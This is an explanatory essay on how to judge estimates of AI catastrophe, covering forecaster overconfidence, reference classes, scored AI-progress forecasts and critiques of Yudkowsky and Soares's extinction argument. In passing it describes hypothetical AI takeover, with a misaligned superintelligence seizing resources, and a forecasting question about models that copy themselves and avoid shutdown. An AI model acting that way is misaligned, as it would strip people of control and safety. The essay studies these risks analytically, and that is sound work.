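The estimates of AI catastrophe that most people hear about are not a random sample. Estimates differ partly because of error, and the highest ones are likely to come from people who erred upward. If 100 researchers share evidence that supports a 50 percent risk, random errors might spread their estimates so that about two-thirds land between 27 and 73 percent. The highest of the 100 estimates will then typically be about 92 percent and the lowest about 8 percent. With 1,000 researchers, the extremes will be about 96 and 4 percent. A journalist who interviews only the two most extreme researchers will report a deep disagreement, even though both have the same evidence.

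Ordinary calibration curves don't fully correct for this, because they include questions on which nearly everyone was confident. A 95 percent forecast is probably less reliable when most other informed people give a much lower number, as they do for AI catastrophe. This is a reason to moderate the best-known estimates, both high and low, by more than the tables suggest.

Expressing more confidence than one has can also improve one's reputation. During a discussion in Tetlock's class of the analysts who searched for Osama bin Laden, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that "saying 100 percent and being right means you're the go-to person". Daniel Kahneman added that the risk is very small, so someone who believes 95 percent may do best to say 100, because she will look brilliant 19 times out of 20. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that the most confident members of a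 group can also be the most influential, which makes the group more overconfident.

Forecasting tournaments try to remove this temptation with scoring rules under which people do best on average when they state what they believe. But the usual rule, squared error, penalizes exaggeration only slightly. A person who is right to believe 95 percent has an expected error of 0.0475 if she says 95 and 0.05 if she says 100. Tetlock noted that other scoring rules are far harsher, and that under some of them a forecaster who says 100 percent and is wrong can never recover. People who make public statements about AI catastrophe face no such penalty.

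These incentives don't show that any particular person is exaggerating. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are well known partly because they have worked on the problem for years. Some people in more cautious institutions may also understate their fears to seem respectable.

Selection also affects surveys. According to figures quoted by commenters on the tournament's announcement, about 42 percent of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of its superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' 3 percent may therefore be higher than a random sample of AI researchers would give. Selection was also a problem for the superforecasters, who had earned their title mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within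 about a year.

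## Is AI catastrophe the kind of event these results describe?

These corrections assume that estimates of AI catastrophe have error rates similar to those of quiz answers or political forecasts. Many people doubt this because nobody has built a superintelligence and humanity has never gone extinct. Whether that makes the data irrelevant depends on whether we compare an estimate of AI catastrophe with past events or with past judgments.

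### Events and judgments

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to have an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers. This uses a reference class of events. If a friend says he is 99 percent sure that a restaurant is open, we might instead count how often he, or people like him, have been right when they were that sure. This uses a reference class of judgments. An event can be the first of its kind even if people have made thousands of forecasts like the one that predicts it.

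Before 1969, for example, no crew had landed on the Moon. But if an engineer had said that the first landing was 99.9 percent certain to succeed, a skeptic could have checked how often engineers had been right when they were that certain about other untried machines. Tetlock's experts also forecast events with no exact precedent, such as Quebec's secession from Canada, and more than a quarter of the outcomes they called sure things didn't happen. If anything, we should expect near-certain forecasts to be less reliable when the event is new, because the forecaster has had no similar events to learn from.

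Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that superforecasters' record on short-term questions with plenty of precedents is no evidence that their estimates for an unprecedented event are accurate. This is a good reason not to accept their 0.38 percent estimate on reputation alone. But it doesn't justify being 95 percent sure of catastrophe either, because if forecasting skill doesn't carry over from one kind of question to another, nobody has shown the skill that such a confident forecast requires.

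We still need classes of events, because hit rates depend on how common the events are. Suppose an expert is nearly certain beforehand that a disaster will happen in 40 percent of the cases where it does and 5 percent of the cases where it doesn't. If 1,000 of 2,000 possible disasters happen, he will be nearly certain 450 times and right 400 of those times, a hit rate of 89 percent. If only 100 of the 2,000 happen, he will be nearly certain 135 times and right 40 of those times, a hit rate of 30 percent. He can avoid this drop by being more cautious when disasters are rare, but only if he knows they are rare. In the recalibration formula, *b* comes from the record of judgments, and p₀ can come from a class of events.

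### Which judgments are similar enough

Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class we choose. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as a difficulty for the theory that probabilities are frequencies, but Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it also arise for the main rival theories, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So Yampolskiy couldn't escape the problem by saying that 99.99 percent is just how strongly he believes in catastrophe. He would still have to decide which past cases should influence his belief.

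Judgments can also be grouped in many ways. The share of certain claims that proved right ranged from 30 percent in the Swedish stock market study to 98.7 percent on the students' practice exam. Someone who expects catastrophe might choose a group with a better record. Soares compares his forecast to predicting that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game, and predictions that a much stronger player will beat a weaker one nearly always come true. A critic might compare it to specialists' long-range forecasts in their own field, on which Tetlock's experts were overconfident by more than 20 percentage points.

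To accept the chess comparison, we must already believe that a superintelligence would oppose us and be far stronger, which is much of what the argument for catastrophe is supposed to establish. But people on both sides can agree that the forecast is about something new and comes from specialists who have had no feedback on similar forecasts. A reference class based on these features is a better starting point, even if it leaves out something important about the argument.

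A narrower class contains fewer cases. Nobody has scored a large set of near-certain forecasts that looked decades ahead, and even the results for 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders don't separate forecasts of 95 percent from forecasts of 60 percent. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The existing data therefore give us good reason to doubt a claim of near certainty about AI, but they aren't enough to determine exactly how much to lower the estimate.

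### What comparable events suggest

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for classes of events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. The table gives the survey's figures for the chance of human extinction within 50 years. The averages give more weight to entries that Freitas-Groff found more plausible.

| Reference class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Weighted average |
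|---|---|---|---|
| Species faced with a more capable newcomer | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Near 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Deaths caused by existing AI systems | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to species faced with a more capable newcomer. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) and 67 percent of megafauna genera died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are only one intelligent species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other great apes. Averaging over the eight living great ape species, including humans, lowers the 50 percent to 6.25 percent, and averaging over about 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11 percent. The rate is also lower if the victims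 considered are all mammals, since the survey projects that only about 16 percent of mammal species will die out within a century. People are in a better position than the mammoths were because they may be able to design the newcomer, but a superhuman AI might be much further ahead of us than we were of mammoths.

Known extinction threats give by far the lowest average. Freitas-Groff thinks these figures are probably too low for AI, because it is hard to kill every human by accident, while an AI pursuing a goal might do it deliberately.

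The figures for earlier inventions depend heavily on the risk assumed at the start. Freitas-Groff listed inventions that people at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity, and grouped similar ones together. If *n* groups haven't caused extinction, the formula puts the risk from the next one at 1/(2*n* + 2). This is 5 percent with nine groups but 50 percent with none, so the 5 percent partly reflects the starting assumption. The record also doesn't rule out a much higher risk. If each of the nine groups had carried a 40 percent chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1 percent chance of surviving them all (0.6⁹).

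Even the method of averaging changes the estimated risk of extinction about a hundredfold. An ordinary weighted average over all the classes is about 4 percent. Averaging on the log odds scale, which gives tiny probabilities much more influence, lowers it to about 0.03 percent. Freitas-Groff's averages for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control are 16 to 26 percent. The risk of AI catastrophe in the wider sense, which includes permanent loss of control, should lie between the extinction estimates and these averages.

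Freitas-Groff describes the survey as rough and intends its figures as a starting point. Someone who starts at 4 percent can still reach 95 percent, but she needs further evidence that favors catastrophe by a factor of more than 450. She would need evidence against catastrophe by a factor of about four to reach 1 percent, the superforecasters' median estimate if human-level AI arrives by 2070, and by a factor of more than 40,000 to reach one in a million. An extremely low estimate therefore needs at least as much evidence as a very high one.

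### Failed predictions of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and so far they have been wrong. Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes another user's argument for dismissing the idea of a technological singularity because it resembles earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. The user put the success rate of such beliefs at 0 percent.

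The observed success rate of extinction predictions can only be zero, because nobody would be left to record a success. If 100 inhabited planets each face ten threats in turn, and each threat has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, about 35 planets will survive (100 × 0.9¹⁰). Historians on all 35 will report that all ten predictions of doom failed, and so will historians on planets where the threats were imaginary.

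Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can treat their survival as evidence that the threats were small. Even if they can, the evidence here is weak. If each threat had only a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, about 90 of the 100 planets would survive, compared with 35 if the chance were 10 percent. Survival therefore favors the lower risk by only about 2.6 to 1.

But survivorship doesn't excuse every failed prediction, because we can sometimes tell afterwards whether the danger was real. Nobody was close to building world-destroying nanotechnology in 2010, the year by which Yudkowsky had once expected it to kill everyone. Humanity didn't escape by luck, so the forecast counts against his judgment at the time. It is much harder to fault someone who expected a nuclear war in 1962, because luck may have helped prevent one.

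Predictions of lesser disasters don't have the survivorship problem, because people survive to record the ones that come true. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and far fewer did. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded gasoline would slowly poison the public, and it did. Neither case shows how often such warnings come true, since people usually pick examples that suit their argument. A fair test needs a list of predictions recorded before the outcomes were known. Tetlock's 25-year study comes closest. When specialists in the study gave a country better-than-even odds of acquiring nuclear weapons, it usually did, but anyone who treated those forecasts as certain would often have been wrong.

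Small disasters can sometimes help us estimate the risk of larger ones. Freitas-Groff tried this with a database of AI incidents, fitting several curves to the number of people killed and extending them to eight billion deaths. No curve passed a statistical test of how well it fit the data, which included at most a few dozen fatal incidents. Some curves gave a risk of zero, which is more likely to reflect the choice of curve than anything about AI. The calculation also assumes that future systems will be like those already in use.

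### The dispute over the outside view

Taking the outside view means forecasting a case from the record of similar cases, while taking the inside view means forecasting it from its own details. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* traces the terms to a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. The outside view works best on everyday plans. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had also finished it one day before the deadline.

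The economist Robin Hanson applied the outside view to AI. His *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, presents history as a series of abrupt jumps in the growth rate. By the figures Yudkowsky quotes, the human population doubled every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated that the economy would double every week or two in the next period. He also warned that people would make excuses for treating this jump as an exception, partly to show off their inside knowledge. The pattern is better evidence about the speed of the next jump than about its safety. Our ancestors must have survived all the earlier jumps for us to be here, but many of the species that early humans met died out.

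Yudkowsky replied that anyone can play "reference class tennis". He could put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to continue much as before will be wrong. Whatever happened, someone could find a fitting precedent afterwards. He accepts the outside view for homework because past essays resemble a new one as closely as they resemble one another. Self-improving AI, he argues, doesn't resemble past cases that closely, so he prefers to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions.

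In the comments, Hanson denied trying to end the discussion. He wrote that the two views lie on a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features whose value is widely known, and inside views on deeper abstractions and longer chains of inference. He argued that the abstractions need to be well grounded, and he thought Yudkowsky should examine the track record of people who had reasoned with ideas like "intelligence" and "self-improving". Freitas-Groff replies differently to the charge of reference class tennis, arguing that some classes are more plausible than others and that we can at least see which ones a person needs to reach a very high or very low probability.

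Yudkowsky's test counts heavily against using mammoths or the invention of farming to put a number on AI risk. It counts less against using the calibration results, because people who were nearly certain were wrong too often on tasks as different as quiz answers about absinthe, odds on causes of death and forecasts about Quebec. A forecast of AI catastrophe could share this problem without closely resembling any of them. But the judgments studied include few arguments that people have refined for 20 years, so they may not represent such arguments fairly.

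Part of the disagreement is about what "outside view" means. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), describes someone who claimed that nobody has ever seen an AI takeoff, so any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. He found people using the term for trend extrapolation, deference to surveys, averages of several methods and distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worried that the shared name gave these other methods the good reputation of reference class forecasting, and he recommended dropping the term. A reviewer of the post found this too absolute and said that remembering the outside view had often improved his own forecasts. *Model Combination and Adjustment*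 makes the milder suggestion of saying "an outside view", to make it clear that there are others.

Kokotajlo objects to people who notice one bias, adjust their estimate by however much feels right and ignore biases in the other direction. Some critics of high estimates do this, for example by lowering 95 percent to 20 percent because "experts are overconfident." Using a measured hit rate is closer to what Kahneman and Lovallo meant, though choosing which hit rate to use still takes judgment.

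### Should these probabilities guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all such estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic from past cases, a reliable theory or her own judgment, and that none of these works for extinction from AI. They admit that no event has a perfect reference class and that similarity to past cases is a matter of degree. Past data are an excellent guide to coin tosses, a good one to car accidents and a rougher one to politics. But they argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

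Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of precedents. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to calculate how large an impact would ruin global agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics, so forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed by at least a factor of 100, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

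Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't use track records to decide whom to believe about very small risks. One forecaster might always give the true probability of an event, while another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under squared error. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

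This is a strong objection to trusting anyone's precise estimate of a tiny risk. But a track record of a few dozen near-certain forecasts is often enough to reveal serious overconfidence.

The argument also counts against confident low estimates. If no precedent, theory or track record can justify an estimate of 10 percent, none can justify 0.01 percent either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the published estimates may be vast overestimates, and say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A commenter on the essay asks how they can be confident of this if the uncertainty applies in both directions. *Not Even Wrong* is more consistent. It rejects the investor Marc Andreessen's estimate of 0 percent as well as the high ones, because nobody can rule out an event whose conditions have never been tested.

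Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify the probabilities they rely on, and that a liberal state shouldn't base burdensome rules on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious argument about who has to make the case for a law, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

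They recommend policies that would help across a range of estimates and be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The same commenter replies that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Some decisions can't meet both conditions. A ban on building superintelligence would be very costly if the risk is negligible and might be essential if it is 95 percent, so a government that decides for or against one is acting on at least a rough estimate, even if it publishes no number.

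Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results and economic effects. Those forecasts resolve often enough for people to find out who is good at making them.

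## How well have forecasts about AI itself turned out?

Most forecasts of AI milestones that have resolved over the past several years underestimated progress. Forecasters were often confident that AI would not reach some level by a given date, and then it did. These failures are good evidence against confident forecasts of slow progress, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a person can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about the consequences.

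### The 2022 tournament

The closest scored record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate of extinction from AI. Its 169 participants also answered shorter-term questions, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

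| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters were 97.7 percent confident that AI wouldn't reach gold in time, but it did. They were more confident than someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent.

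A calibrated forecaster would rarely be this unlucky. If the superforecasters' probabilities were correct and the four results were independent, all four would happen in only about one in 32,000 tournaments. They weren't independent, since better language models would raise all of these scores. But even if the results had been perfectly linked, the chance of all four couldn't have exceeded that of the least likely one, 2.3 percent. For the experts, the figures are one in 500 and 8.6 percent. The results therefore favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if the four were independent, and by about 4 to 1 if they were perfectly linked.

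The experts did better on AI, but expecting more from technology does not generally make forecasts more accurate. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

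Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the average participant, like Tetlock's experts, failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

### Accuracy and views on long-term risk

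The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither critics of high estimates nor people who expect catastrophe can cite the tournament's best forecasters as support for their view.

A set of 38 questions measures skill poorly, so this result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for judging long-term risk. Suppose that only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would then show up as 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), which is about the smallest correlation that a test on 169 people can distinguish from zero. The questions also covered many subjects, including bioweapons, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, and too few were about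 AI to give each person a reliable score on AI. Someone who predicts hydrogen prices well may have no special insight into whether people can control a superintelligence.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI as capable as people in every area. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

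### Other forecasts of AI progress

Other forecasters also expected slow progress. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two of the benchmarks used in the tournament. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the best score on MATH was 50.3 percent, in the far upper tail of their predictions. Forecasters were too cautious again in a follow-up contest for 2023. The same review concludes that experts were even further off than forecasters, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the professional forecasters missed by the most and that Steinhardt's own predictions were among the best calibrated. In a separate survey in mid-2022, machine learning researchers expected AI to need years to write a high school history essay, but ChatGPT came out a few months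 later.

People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's forecasts of where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most of these people were recruited through a newsletter and social media. Three-quarters of all 421 gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

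| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

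About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure contained the answer. Over these six questions and one about public opinion, 702 of the 906 ranges did, or 77 percent. That is far better than people did with ranges in the early laboratory studies. Evidently someone can be worried about AI and still be well calibrated about it. But the forecasts covered only a year, and the ranges did worst on revenue, where just 58 percent contained the answer. The respondents who gave ranges may also have been more careful than the rest.

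Most forecasts for 2026 underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Developments those leaders predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

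Benjamin Todd, a writer who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, also made forecasts that were too low. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. AI reached 40 percent a year before that date and 94 percent by September 2026. One reason he gives is that he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster trend that began in 2024.

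The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem or helping substantially by 2040 at 60 percent.

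Some forecasts overestimated the pace of change. *AI 2027*, a scenario describing an especially fast path to superintelligence, has been among the most accurate predictions, but events have moved only 70 to 90 percent as fast as it predicted. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his article doesn't show how often AI forecasts in general are right. Many people missed the same acceleration, so their failures shouldn't count as dozens of separate mistakes.

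The panel's members have since raised their expectations. In April and May 2026, they predicted the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so AI had already made most of the progress predicted for the year.

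On some questions, superforecasters are no longer more cautious than experts. They expect AI to handle eight-hour tasks at the same reliability by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030. The panel also repeated a question about how much AI would affect society by 2040, and over nine months superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as experts did. This is some reason to trust superforecasters' current forecasts of AI progress more than their forecasts from 2022.

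### Predicting capability and predicting harm

Someone who underestimated AI progress should probably raise her estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next few decades. Suppose she raises the chance of superintelligence within 20 years from 20 to 60 percent. If she thinks superintelligence would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, her overall estimate rises from 1 to 3 percent. If she thinks the chance would be 95 percent, it rises from 19 to 57 percent. Her estimate triples either way, but the faster progress does little to show whether 5 or 95 percent is right. It may make a catastrophe from superintelligence somewhat more likely, because developers would have less time to learn how to control AI.

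The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for near-term events that would settle the disagreement. It brought together 22 people from two camps, one putting the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but hardly moved closer together. They considered many questions that would resolve by 2030, and the best was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

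The concerned group gave an 88 percent chance, and the skeptics 90 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The two groups disagreed about what would follow and when. The skeptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent if an independent evaluator concluded that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They thought this had only about a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030.

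The two camps were much closer over a longer period, giving 40 and 30 percent chances to a wider set of disasters caused by AI within the next 1,000 years. The recent record on benchmarks is a good reason for a skeptic to raise her estimate for this century if it is low mainly because she expects dangerous AI to take longer, but a much weaker reason if she expects people to keep AI under control.

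Researchers have scored very few forecasts of harm from AI. The closest examples in the 2025 survey are about OpenAI's risk ratings for its models. Epoch AI reports that the median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65 percent that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30 percent that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. But these ratings describe what a model could help someone do, not damage done, so predicting them is still closer to forecasting capability. The respondents were less successful at predicting how people would react. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

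### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

An individual's record might be more informative than a group's, and people have argued about Eliezer Yudkowsky's more than anyone else's. In June 2022, after Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote about that record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

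Two of his examples are predictions that had clearly failed. Yudkowsky made one of them, the forecast about nanotechnology and 2010, when he was about 20. In the other, from 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

Garfinkel's other examples are harder to score. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement discovering a few deep insights and building an AI that could rewrite itself and rapidly transform the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated content. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's view better, though Garfinkel notes that Hanson also praised a project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky's early arguments for AI risk had important gaps, and that Yudkowsky was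 too confident in them at the time even if the conclusion was right. Someone who finds those arguments convincing will not count that confidence as a mistake.

The two clear failures are relevant because in both, as in his present forecast, Yudkowsky expected a new technology to transform or end the world soon. But he made both forecasts within the same few years of his youth and based them on similar ideas, so they may amount to one mistake. He also gave the dates as guesses without probabilities, so it is impossible to say how badly calibrated he was.

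Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would give a better impression. The selection limits what the examples can show. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 predictions at 95 percent confidence will still be wrong about five times, and a critic could list those failures. The list would look the same if she had made only ten such predictions and missed half.

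The researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who develops new ideas, and that many cautious people have no such failures because they have made no big claims. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had been one of the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and that the growing number of people who share his concerns was better evidence about him than Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and assigning accurate probabilities are different skills. The first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is to be true, and may be early partly because he needs less evidence than others.

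Ngo thought that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident. He suggested correcting for this, for example by halving a 90 percent probability to 45 percent, and then giving the corrected view substantial weight. He argued that an error of this size would rarely change a decision, because knowing which dangers to consider matters more than knowing their exact probabilities.

Another researcher, Rohin Shah, objected that the difference between a high estimate and a nearly certain one could change decisions enormously. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic from causing extinction helps in only one future in 10,000. If the risk from AI is 50 percent, it helps in half of them, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. Shah had heard the 99.99 percent figure secondhand and wasn't sure that it was Yudkowsky's.

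After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he hadn't adequately supported his main claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He said he should have explained that he had picked the examples that came to mind, and that he might drop the one about the use of a theorem on rational choice in arguments for AI risk. But he still believed the record suggested a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He rejected the comparison of the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high school essay, because Yudkowsky had founded an organization and spent years working on the danger.

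### The Olympiad disagreement

Yudkowsky did better in a later disagreement with Paul Christiano. In 2021 the two argued about whether AI would advance fairly smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in more sudden jumps. They looked for a question on which their forecasts differed, and chose whether an AI would be able to win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

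The result favors Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least 2 to 1, and over the superforecasters' 2.3 percent by at least 7 to 1. Someone who thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to understand AI progress better should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one, if this were her only evidence. That is a modest change. Christiano may still be well calibrated, because events with an 8 percent chance happen about one time in 12. The gold medal also doesn't show that progress comes in sudden jumps, since steady progress faster than Christiano expected would have produced the same result.

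The Olympiad forecast also isn't evidence of how reliable Yudkowsky is when he is nearly certain, because he said only that the probability was at least 16 percent. Measuring that reliability would require collecting all of his confident predictions, including the successful ones. Garfinkel considered a fuller accounting but decided it would take too much time.

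## Can a detailed argument justify more confidence than track records allow?

Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction on an argument, not on their forecasting record. They think the argument makes extinction easy to predict if people build superintelligence with anything like present methods. If the argument is sound, it hardly matters how often quiz-takers and political experts have been wrong about other things. But people can be wrong about whether an argument is sound, and a near-certain estimate has to allow for that.

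### Easy calls

Some outcomes are easy to predict even when nobody can predict how they will come about. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this under the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" in *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to their book. One of the book's examples, described in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, is an ice cube in hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, even though nobody can predict the path of every molecule. Another example is a person playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. She will lose, but predicting which moves will beat her would require playing about as well as Stockfish.

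Soares reasons about timing in the same way. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he said AI might reach critical thresholds this year or in ten years, but that it is much easier to predict that it will reach them eventually.

Doubts about any one story of how AI kills everyone therefore do little to weaken the thesis. The book includes such a story, but Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that it "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. Similarly, any particular 40-move game between a novice and Stockfish has almost no chance of occurring, but the novice would lose nearly every game they might play.

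Wikipedia's article on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarizes the argument, which has roughly four premises:

1. Developers who use present methods can't choose the goals that a superintelligence will pursue.
2. The goals it ends up with are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human values.
3. It won't care about people, but it will want resources that they need.
4. It will be better than people at getting what it wants, so it will win, as Stockfish does.

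If all four premises are true, humanity loses and dies out. Someone who gives each one a 95 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives all four together only an 81 percent chance (0.95⁴). To be 95 percent sure of all four, she would have to be nearly 99 percent sure of each.

The chess example supports only the fourth premise, and only partly. Even Stockfish can't win with a lone king, so the outcome would depend on a superintelligence's starting resources as well as its intelligence. The example also depends on the program trying to win. If there were a 20 percent chance that it was trying to help the novice, her chance of winning would be about 20 percent, however strong the program was.

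Predictions that a strong chess program will beat a weak player, or that ice will melt, also rest on repeated observation. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to show by argument alone that extinction is just as easy to predict. In the Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) denies that they have done so.

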